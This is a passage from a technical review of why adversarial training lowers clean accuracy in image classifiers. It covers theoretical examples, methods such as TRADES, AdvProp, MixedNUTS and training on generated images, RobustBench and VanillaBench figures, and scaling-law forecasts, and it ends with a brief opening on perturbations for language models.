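| TRADES, strongest penalty | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |

Adversarial training finds functions that fit the training images and whose outputs change gradually with the input, as the theory requires, but they do badly on new images. On SVHN, adding dropout to robust self-training on labelled images alone raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%, while ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5.

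### Classifiers that are too simple

Accurate and robust classifiers may exist but be more complex than the ones researchers train. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each input value equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and the opposite label with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each value by up to 0.5.

With 40,000 input values, their sum averages 800 in the direction of the label and has a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. Random changes of ±0.5 typically shift the sum by 100. An attacker can shift it by 20,000. A classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely:

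| Classifier | Clean | Random ±0.5 | Worst case within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input value | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Sum of 101 values | 58% | 57% | almost 0% |
| Sum of all 40,000 values | 99.997% | 99.98% | almost 0% |
| Sum of all 40,000 values after rounding | 99.997% | 99.997%* | 99.997%* |

*Provided that a value changed by exactly 0.5 still rounds back to the original, which it does because the halfway point is at 0.

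Linear classifiers gain clean accuracy by using more values, and each added value gives the attacker more to work with. For those that simply add up some of the values, Nakkiran proved that

(error under attack) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive constant γ. A small clean error therefore forces an error under attack close to 1. Rounding escapes the conflict, much as the thresholds in the MNIST network did.

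Robustness can require much more computation than rounding. In Nakkiran's other example, most of the input is random bits, and the label is a function of those bits that is extremely hard to compute. The input also includes the label itself, scaled down enough for the attacker to erase it. An ordinary classifier can read this value and always be right on clean inputs, but a robust classifier has to compute the function, which can take exponentially longer. Nakkiran acknowledged that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but one that is merely too hard for a network of a given size would have the same effect.

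In another artificial two-class problem, *How benign is benign overfitting?* found that three small networks drew much simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, and were much less robust. But simple boundaries cannot be the whole explanation for photographs. The wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 was complex enough to fit every attacked training image and still lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert likewise found that networks built for robustness can fit the training set robustly, and can do well on new images when they don't have to be robust, but struggle to be robust on new images.

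### How far the best boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, removed the restriction to simple classifiers. In their two-class setting, a classifier can be any region of the input space, and the data distribution is known exactly. They compared the boundary of the classifier with the fewest errors under attack to that of the classifier with the fewest clean errors. The two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the second is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners.

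A rough calculation shows where these powers come from. An attack can change the classification of any input within ε of the boundary, so a shorter boundary means fewer errors under attack. Cutting a tip of size h off a corner shortens the boundary in proportion to h, which removes errors in proportion to εh. It also adds clean errors in proportion to h³, because the tip has an area of about h² and the two classes are nearly equally likely that close to the boundary. The reduction exceeds the increase until h is about √ε. Shifting a smooth curved boundary by s removes about εs in errors and adds about s², so the reduction exceeds the increase only until s is about ε.

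The theorem limits the position of the boundary but does not directly limit the loss of clean accuracy. That loss should be smaller than the shift suggests, because the inputs between the two boundaries are nearly ambiguous. By the same rough calculation, the loss is of order ε² for a smooth boundary and at most of order ε for one with corners.

An earlier estimate by two of the three mathematicians was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). In 3,072 dimensions, this is 0.999 for a budget of ε = 0.1, which sets practically no limit. The powers of ε in the new estimates do not depend on d, although the constants do, typically growing in proportion to d or some power of it. The proof also assumes that every point in the space has some chance of occurring and that one class becomes steadily more likely with distance from the boundary. Photographs violate the first assumption because they leave most of the space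 empty, so the theorem gives no figure for CIFAR-10.

With a finite training set, Morris and colleagues' result requires about ε^(−Cd) examples, where ε is the perturbation budget, d is the number of dimensions, and C is between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and C = 1.5, that is 10¹⁵ examples in ten dimensions and 10⁴⁶⁰⁸ for CIFAR-10-sized images.

### Robust classifiers that cannot be learned

Prach and Lampert showed that some tasks need exponentially many examples to learn robustly, so such numbers are not always the result of a wasteful proof. In their "No Free Robustness" result, for any training set size there is a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning method reaches 51% robust accuracy on average.

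One constructed dataset has 50,000 training examples with 23 values per input. The first 22 values are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million possible patterns, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each pattern. The last value is the label multiplied by a very small number, as in Nakkiran's example. A classifier that uses only this value labels every clean input correctly.

An attacker can set the last value to 0, and the learner then has to rely on the table. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the patterns, and the labels of the others are independent of the training data. Using the labels in the training set and guessing the rest gives a robust accuracy of about 50.6%. If the learner ignores the last value to be robust, its clean accuracy falls by 49 points, to the same 50.6%, even though a classifier that contained the whole table would be 100% accurate with or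 without an attack.

This gap is much larger than the one Schmidt and colleagues found, in which robust learning can need about √d times as many examples. It is also close to the largest possible, because Prach and Lampert proved that when a classifier robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ exists, about 37 · (1/δ)^d examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy against perturbations half that size.

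Labels in photographs are not arbitrary, so a classifier can generalise from one frog to another, but Prach and Lampert still found a milder version of the same pattern. More training data reliably raised robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found that networks could classify CIFAR-10 images well using only directions along which the images hardly vary. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network has to learn from the remaining signals, which are harder to use.

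### On and off the data manifold

Another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is based on how little of the input space photographs occupy. Researchers often picture photographs as lying on a thin curved surface in that space, called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one realistic image into another, for example by rotating an object, while moving off it gives images that no camera would produce. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, a classifier could in principle classify them correctly without changing its answers on real images.

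Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on a dataset whose manifold they knew because they had generated it from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of size. They attacked the networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, then searched the manifold for the letter image closest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

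Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold, by changing the position, angle and shape of a letter instead of its pixels. Like ordinary mistakes, these errors became rarer as the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, in step with the test error. Training on the worst such changes lowered the test error, especially when training images were scarce, so choosing the worst case does not by itself harm clean accuracy. The benefit was smaller on images of handwritten characters and clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold with a learned image generator, but training on worst-case shifts and rotations restored the benefit.

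For ordinarily trained networks of a fixed design, more data lowered the test error without making pixel attacks more successful. Adversarial training on pixel attacks raised the test error on the letters, but using 1.5 to 2 times as much training data removed the increase. Stutz and colleagues attribute the increase to the network having to learn the noise-like perturbations as well as the letters. Small grey letters are much easier to classify than photographs, and CIFAR-10 evidently needs more extra data, since training on eleven times as many images recovered less than half of the lost accuracy there.

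Leaving the data manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because random noise leaves it too and networks mostly withstand random noise. Errors can also lie on the manifold, as they did on Gilmer's spheres, although each sphere is a 499-dimensional manifold in a 500-dimensional space.

### Class regions with thousands of dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space off the manifold a network assigns to each class. They started from images of pure random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions these images occupied.

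One of their measures, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their principal directions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it ranges from 1, if all the variation is along one direction, to 3,072, if the images vary equally in every direction. The other measure estimates the dimension from distances between nearest neighbours, but gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

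| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, including photographs of other classes. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with randomly placed ellipsoids in a 3,072-dimensional cube. Two random points in the cube have an average squared distance of 512. The average squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid extends in more dimensions.

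The test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, most of them from RobustBench. More robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random noise images were further from those regions, with the squared distance rising from almost zero to about 600. These two findings are partly linked because the search starts from noise that varies equally in every direction. If a network accepts the images after small changes, the accepted images still vary in nearly every direction. The correlation also doesn't show whether lower-dimensional regions cause robustness or only accompany it.

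For most networks, the accepted images still looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable, all from the classes with the smallest regions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable horse, dog and deer belonged to regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The problem also occurs with larger images and in networks trained without fixed labels. CLIP, which matches images with text, had regions with a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

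Salvatore and colleagues did not measure whether shrinking these regions lowers clean accuracy. In principle, a network could become more robust without changing its answer on any real image, because almost all of the space it would have to give up contains no photographs.

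## Methods that reduce the loss, and how large it is now (2019–2026)

The best robust networks for a perturbation budget of 8/255 now label about 93% to 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87% in 2017. Much of that improvement came from better synthetic training images. Changes to the training objective have mostly let researchers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Other methods avoid part of the accuracy loss by treating clean and attacked images differently inside the network, or by combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one.

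### The weight on robustness

A classifier can fail on an image under attack because it already mislabels the clean image, or because the image lies too close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this to split the robust error exactly:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that a perturbation within the budget can push across the boundary. The AutoAttack results that RobustBench lists for three wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 split as follows:

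| Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| PGD (2017) | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, has one term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's list of predicted probabilities, and β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets the weight on robustness. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the predictions on the attacked and clean images without using the label, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the image regardless of its class. Implementations usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero when the two predictions are identical, so the attack starts from a tiny random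 displacement and then takes PGD steps. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses the originally recommended β of 6 for CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
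| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 1 to 5 gained about one. On MNIST, where robustness already came with little loss of clean accuracy, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

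The same experiments also tested an older method that penalised the change in prediction under Gaussian noise, without searching for the worst perturbation. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.64%, close to the 95.29% of an ordinary network, but its robust accuracy was 0.15%. TRADES with β = 6 had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61%. Penalising changes in the prediction therefore lowers clean accuracy little unless the penalty applies to the worst change.

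Zhang and colleagues also gave an example in which the two errors must conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches after every interval of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but an attacker can make it wrong on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half of the time, with or without an attack. As β grows, this constant classifier comes to score better on the TRADES objective than the perfect one. But the attacker's changes to an input can also change its correct label, so the example doesn't show that the same conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

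### Smaller budgets and budgets for each image

Trainers can also limit the loss by reducing the perturbations. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, at several ℓ∞ budgets. They then attacked every version at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
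|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 94.7% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 4.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.2% | 28.3% | 71.4% | 10.9% |
| 4/255 | 90.9% | 39.8% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| 8/255 | 86.4% | 45.1% | 60.2% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 halved the loss of clean accuracy and kept 88% of the robust accuracy at 8/255. Drawing a new budget at random during training gave a similar trade-off. It raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6% but lowered its robust accuracy from 43.1% to 39.2%.

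A fixed perturbation budget requires the same minimum distance between every image and the decision boundary, even for images that the network can barely classify. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether these difficult images need the full perturbation. They selected images that a network labelled correctly but that an attacker could make it mislabel with a tenth of the usual budget. Shrinking the training perturbations on these images, even to zero, hardly affected robust accuracy, and a moderate reduction raised clean accuracy. Shrinking the perturbations on the remaining images made the network much less robust.

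Their explanation is that a full-sized attack on a difficult image leaves few patterns the network can use on new images, so fitting the attacked image complicates the decision boundary without making the network more robust.

Their full method, RAAT, reduces these perturbations and adds a second term to the objective. For two altered copies of the same image, it attacks both, blends the results, and asks the network to give the blend a correspondingly blended prediction. The gains over PGD training were small. The figures below are averages of three runs at 8/255, with AutoAttack for robust accuracy:

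| Network and dataset | PGD, clean | RAAT, clean | PGD, robust | RAAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.0% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

An ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100, so RAAT recovered at most about a tenth of the lost accuracy. Earlier methods that trained less strictly on difficult images recovered more but lost robustness. MMA, a 2020 method that adjusts the perturbation budget for each image, had 60.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, but only 18.4% robust accuracy.

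### Between the average and the worst case

Another way to soften the objective is to require the correct label on all but a small share ρ of random perturbations. For each image, training would then minimise the loss that only a share ρ of the perturbations exceeds. When ρ is one half, this is the median loss, which is close to what noise augmentation minimises. As ρ approaches zero, it approaches the maximum loss.

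In thousands of dimensions, even a tiny ρ stays close to noise augmentation. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the 10,000 weak features has mean 0.04 in the direction of the label and standard deviation 0.01. If each feature moves by +0.08 or −0.08 at random, the average shifts the wrong way by more than 0.0038 only once in a million draws. A classifier that follows this average therefore meets the one-in-a-million requirement on 99.985% of examples, without losing any clean accuracy. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.08 still defeats it almost every time.

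Requirements of this kind can suit a user who worries about rare accidents. They avoid the loss in clean accuracy by leaving out the perturbations that cause it, so they do not solve the problem of keeping that accuracy while resisting attacks.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Adversarial examples can raise clean accuracy on ImageNet if the network processes them with separate settings. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first saw the usual loss when they trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image network, with PGD at a budget of 4/255. Its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected that clean and attacked images produce different distributions of activity inside the network.

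Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each internal feature's batch mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. In a batch that is half clean and half attacked, the layer subtracts 2.5, so later layers receive values that are too low for clean images and too high for attacked ones.

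AdvProp, the method of Xie and colleagues, adds a second set of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack the clean batch, using the second set of layers to compute the gradients.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main set.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked batch with the second set.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

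At test time, the network uses only the main set. The extra layers add about 0.5% to the number of weights.

AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%, and a larger network reached 85.5%. The gains were at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. B7's weighted error score on the degraded images of ImageNet-C fell by 6.5 points. Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure, training on attacked images for 175 passes and then finishing on clean ones. It raised B7's accuracy by 0.3 points but left B3 0.2 points below ordinary training.

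These results show that correctly labelled adversarial examples are not bad training data in themselves, because training the shared weights on them improved accuracy on clean images. The larger gains in larger networks suggest that AdvProp acts as a regulariser, as adversarial training did on MNIST in 2014.

The mismatch between clean and attacked images cannot be the whole cause of the loss, though, because the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 made no errors on its clean training images. AdvProp also avoids the hardest part of the task by letting the network compute one function for clean images and another for attacked images. A robust classifier has to use the same function for both, because it receives no indication of which images an attacker has changed.

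Hou and Liu's main method, the Threat Conditional Network, extends this separation from two settings to a continuous range. The network takes the perturbation budget as an extra input, and a small module converts it into a scale and a shift for the internal features. Training draws budgets at random, with zero drawn most often, and minimises the average of the worst loss within each budget. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the network had 94.6% accuracy on clean images and 46.6% under attack at 8/255, close to or better than separate networks trained for each case.

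The network reaches those two figures at different settings of the input. A user has to choose the setting before knowing whether someone has attacked the image, so they can't get both accuracies at once. The approach also worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, where its accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that budget.

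### Changing only a few weights

Adversarial training might lower clean accuracy by changing weights that are unrelated to robustness. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested a method that leaves most weights unchanged. They started from ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and measured the gradient of each weight during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 68% of the total. Setting these weights to zero in an adversarially trained network cut accuracy under PGD attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it to 39.5%.

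SAFT selects the top 5% of weights in the network's main layers and updates only those. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.6%, slightly above the 41.2% from updating every weight, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.6% compared with 85.0%. With the TRADES objective, SAFT had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 87.0% compared with 86.2%. The network's clean accuracy before adversarial training was 96.3%, so most of the loss remained even though more than 95% of the weights never changed. Needless changes to those weights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

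### Generated images

Robust self-training had shown that more images raise clean and robust accuracy together, but suitable photographs ran out. Researchers turned to image generators, especially diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new images resembling their training set. The table follows one design, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first row comes from the PGD runs in *Robust Alignment* and the others from RobustBench:

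| Added training images | Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2026 | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| 500,000 photographs | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 10 million generated | 2023 | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| 20 million generated | 2023 | 92.4% | 67.3% |

The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. Clean accuracy was the same with 100 million images from 2021 as with none, while 20 million from better generators came with a gain of about five points. The training recipes also differ, so the images don't explain every difference.

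RobustBench counts models whose only additional training images are generated as having no extra data, because generators can learn from the CIFAR-10 training set. If the 50,000 original photographs were enough to train a good generator, they contained information about the classes that direct adversarial training had failed to use. This complicates the explanation that there is too little data, because part of the shortage comes from how much information a training method extracts from each image.

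In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the separate effects of network size, number of images and image quality. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of seven different qualities. Better images lowered the loss at every level of computation. With good images, it was most efficient to increase the network and the training set at roughly the same rate, and the record-holding network of 2023 was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the record holder.

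Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 that used 300 million generated images, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the 2023 record holder. Scaling up thus raised robust accuracy by three points but clean accuracy by less than half a point. They used TRADES with β = 5, so they could still have gained some clean accuracy by giving up some robustness.

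On ImageNet, progress has come more from larger and newer models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer that processes an image in small windows.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

A combination of two finished networks can keep most of the robustness of one and much of the accuracy of the other. MixedNUTS (2024) averages their predicted probabilities. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

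p(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x)

Suppose α is 0.6, and an attacker makes the ordinary network put all of its probability on a wrong label. The mixture still picks the correct label if the robust network's probability for it exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, as it would with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network might assign 0.45 to "dog" and 0.30 to "cat". If the ordinary network assigns 0.98 to "cat", the mixture assigns 0.57 to "cat" and at most 0.28 to "dog".

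The mixture works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency by transforming the networks' scores before it averages the probabilities. The transformation has only a few adjustable numbers, and neither network needs further training. Adaptive Smoothing, a related method, uses a third network to set the mixing weight for each image. RobustBench lists these results at 8/255, with the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced:

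| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| Adaptive Smoothing | 95.2% | 68.1% | 85.2% | 38.7% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy over the single network and lost less than one point of robust accuracy. Unlike AdvProp or the Threat Conditional Network, it applies one fixed function to every image, so the user doesn't have to specify whether the image is clean. This shows that a classifier can be about as robust as the best single network on CIFAR-100 and much more accurate, so much of that network's loss of clean accuracy came from how it learned and not from the task. The comparison is not entirely even, because the mixture contains a second large network that may have learned from other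 data.

### How large the gap is now

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but seldom the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel filled this in for the 186 adversarially trained models in VanillaBench, using two main kinds of baseline. One comes from public leaderboards of ordinary classifiers and includes the best model, the median model and the best model available in each year. The other is an ordinary network of the same architecture, with an accuracy taken from a standard model library, a public code project or the paper that introduced the design. The mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points, are:

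| Benchmark | Models | All models, to the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, to the best ordinary model | All models, to a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −5.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −21.2 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −13.1 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

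The gaps to the best ordinary model have several causes. The best ImageNet model in the comparison, CoCa, reached 91.0% accuracy after learning from a huge collection of captioned pictures. A network trained on ImageNet alone would trail it even without adversarial training. Bunzel also calculated the gaps after excluding ordinary models that the leaderboards labelled as using extra data, but this did not remove CoCa, and the best accuracy stayed the same on all three datasets. The mean ImageNet gap to the median ordinary model was 9.5 points, about half the mean gap to the best one.

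Matching the architecture removes one of these causes, but only 90 of the 186 models had an exact match. For another 94, Bunzel used a related design as a proxy. The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, but they distort the result on CIFAR-100. One WideResNet-70-16 there has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies 95.34% for an ordinary version, but that is the accuracy of the proxy, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench lists six single networks of the WideResNet-70-16 design on CIFAR-100, and using 80.75% for all six would reduce the mean gap from 17.5 points to about 15. The mean gap for the exact matches, 14.0 points, is a safer guide.

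The RobustBench leaderboards confirm the mean clean accuracies that VanillaBench gives for the ten most robust CIFAR models, 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 74.87% on CIFAR-100. They also correct some of its details. For example, the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 4.27 points, belongs to Adaptive Smoothing, not MixedNUTS. Some of VanillaBench's captions also contradict its tables. One caption lists every robust CIFAR-10 model as below 64% clean accuracy, although the mean is 87.5%.

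VanillaBench also ranks models by AutoAttack alone. Its top CIFAR-10 model is a version of the Bartoldson network with MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their means. This version's accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which is below the original network's 73.71%. Croce and colleagues invite researchers to submit such attacks to RobustBench so that defences cannot succeed just by being suited to AutoAttack.

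Three of the top ten models on CIFAR-100 combine an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, which raises the group's mean clean accuracy above what adversarial training achieves alone. Without these three, the mean falls from 74.9% to 71.5%, and the gap to the best ordinary model grows from 21 to about 25 points.

The averages over all models have the opposite weakness, because they include old and failed defences. On CIFAR-10, the smallest gap among exact matches is 2.18 points, but that network lost little clean accuracy because it gained almost no robustness (its robust accuracy is 1.35%). At the other extreme, a small network designed for provable robustness has a clean accuracy of 44.7%.

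Even when two networks have the same architecture, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training method, because their training data and recipes can differ. The gap in clean accuracy looks too small if the robust network trained on 20 million generated images and the ordinary one used none. It also looks too small if the ordinary baseline is weak. VanillaBench uses 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but Hou and Liu reached 95.09% with theirs.

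The cleanest comparisons come from teams that trained both kinds of network themselves. All of the following used a budget of about 8/255 and no generated images:

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 84.9% | −10.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 86.4% | −9.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 60.2% | −18.1 |
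| WideResNet-28-10, PGD (2026) | Tiny-ImageNet | 69.8% | 59.8% | −10.0 |
| Pretrained ViT-B, PGD (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | −11.2 |
| Pretrained ViT-B, PGD (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | −22.0 |
| Pretrained ViT-B, PGD (2026) | Tiny-ImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% | −22.1 |

Plain adversarial training thus lowers clean accuracy about as much in 2026 as it did in 2017, when the gap for a wide CIFAR-10 network was 7.9 points. The transformer rows also show that pretraining on ImageNet does not remove the loss. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet far more than the robust network's.

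Training with generated images makes the gap much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-28-10 models of 2023 reached 92.4% to 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.8% to 96.0% for versions trained without worst-case perturbations. Those ordinary versions might also improve with generated images. Extra photographs raised the accuracy of one ordinary CIFAR-10 network by 1.2 points, and if generated images had the same effect, the gap would be about 2 to 5 points. On CIFAR-100, the best networks of this design reach 72.6% to 73.9%, about 5 to 8 points below ordinary versions trained without generated images.

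### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also used their experiments to predict what unlimited scale would achieve on CIFAR-10. They fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The exponents α and β here are fitted constants, unrelated to the mixing weight and the TRADES weight. E is the loss that remains when N and D are both infinite. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the images. With perfect generated images, the formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their own best network needed.

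To find out why robust accuracy would level off, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. The three people averaged 90.5% over all the attacked images, assuming they would get the rest right, which is close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

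Very few people took part, and all of them worked on the project. But the result challenges the assumption that an image keeps its label everywhere within the perturbation budget. Attacks on highly robust networks sometimes turn an image into a convincing example of another class. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can do this too. The network is then trained on a label that no longer fits the image, which could account for some of the lost clean accuracy, though nobody has measured how much.

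The formula predicts robust accuracy, so it can't be used alone to predict how the clean-accuracy gap will change. Clean accuracy is always at least as high as robust accuracy, so if robust accuracy reached a limit of 90%, clean accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. The formula was also fitted to the TRADES loss, which combines a clean-accuracy term with a robustness term.

Results since then fit the forecast that scale would bring only slow progress, but they are a weak test of it. The 73.71% from 2024 is still the highest confirmed robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, whose newest entries are also from 2024. The 2026 methods described above used much smaller networks and no generated images, and none came near that figure.

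## Random and worst-case perturbations in language models (2019–2026)

Adversarial training raised ordinary test scores on several language tasks. However, text needs a different kind of perturbation from images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Swapping one token can reverse a sentence's meaning and so change its correct label. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the step from text to tokens also has no gradient. An attack therefore can't follow a gradient from one word to another the way PGD does with pixels.

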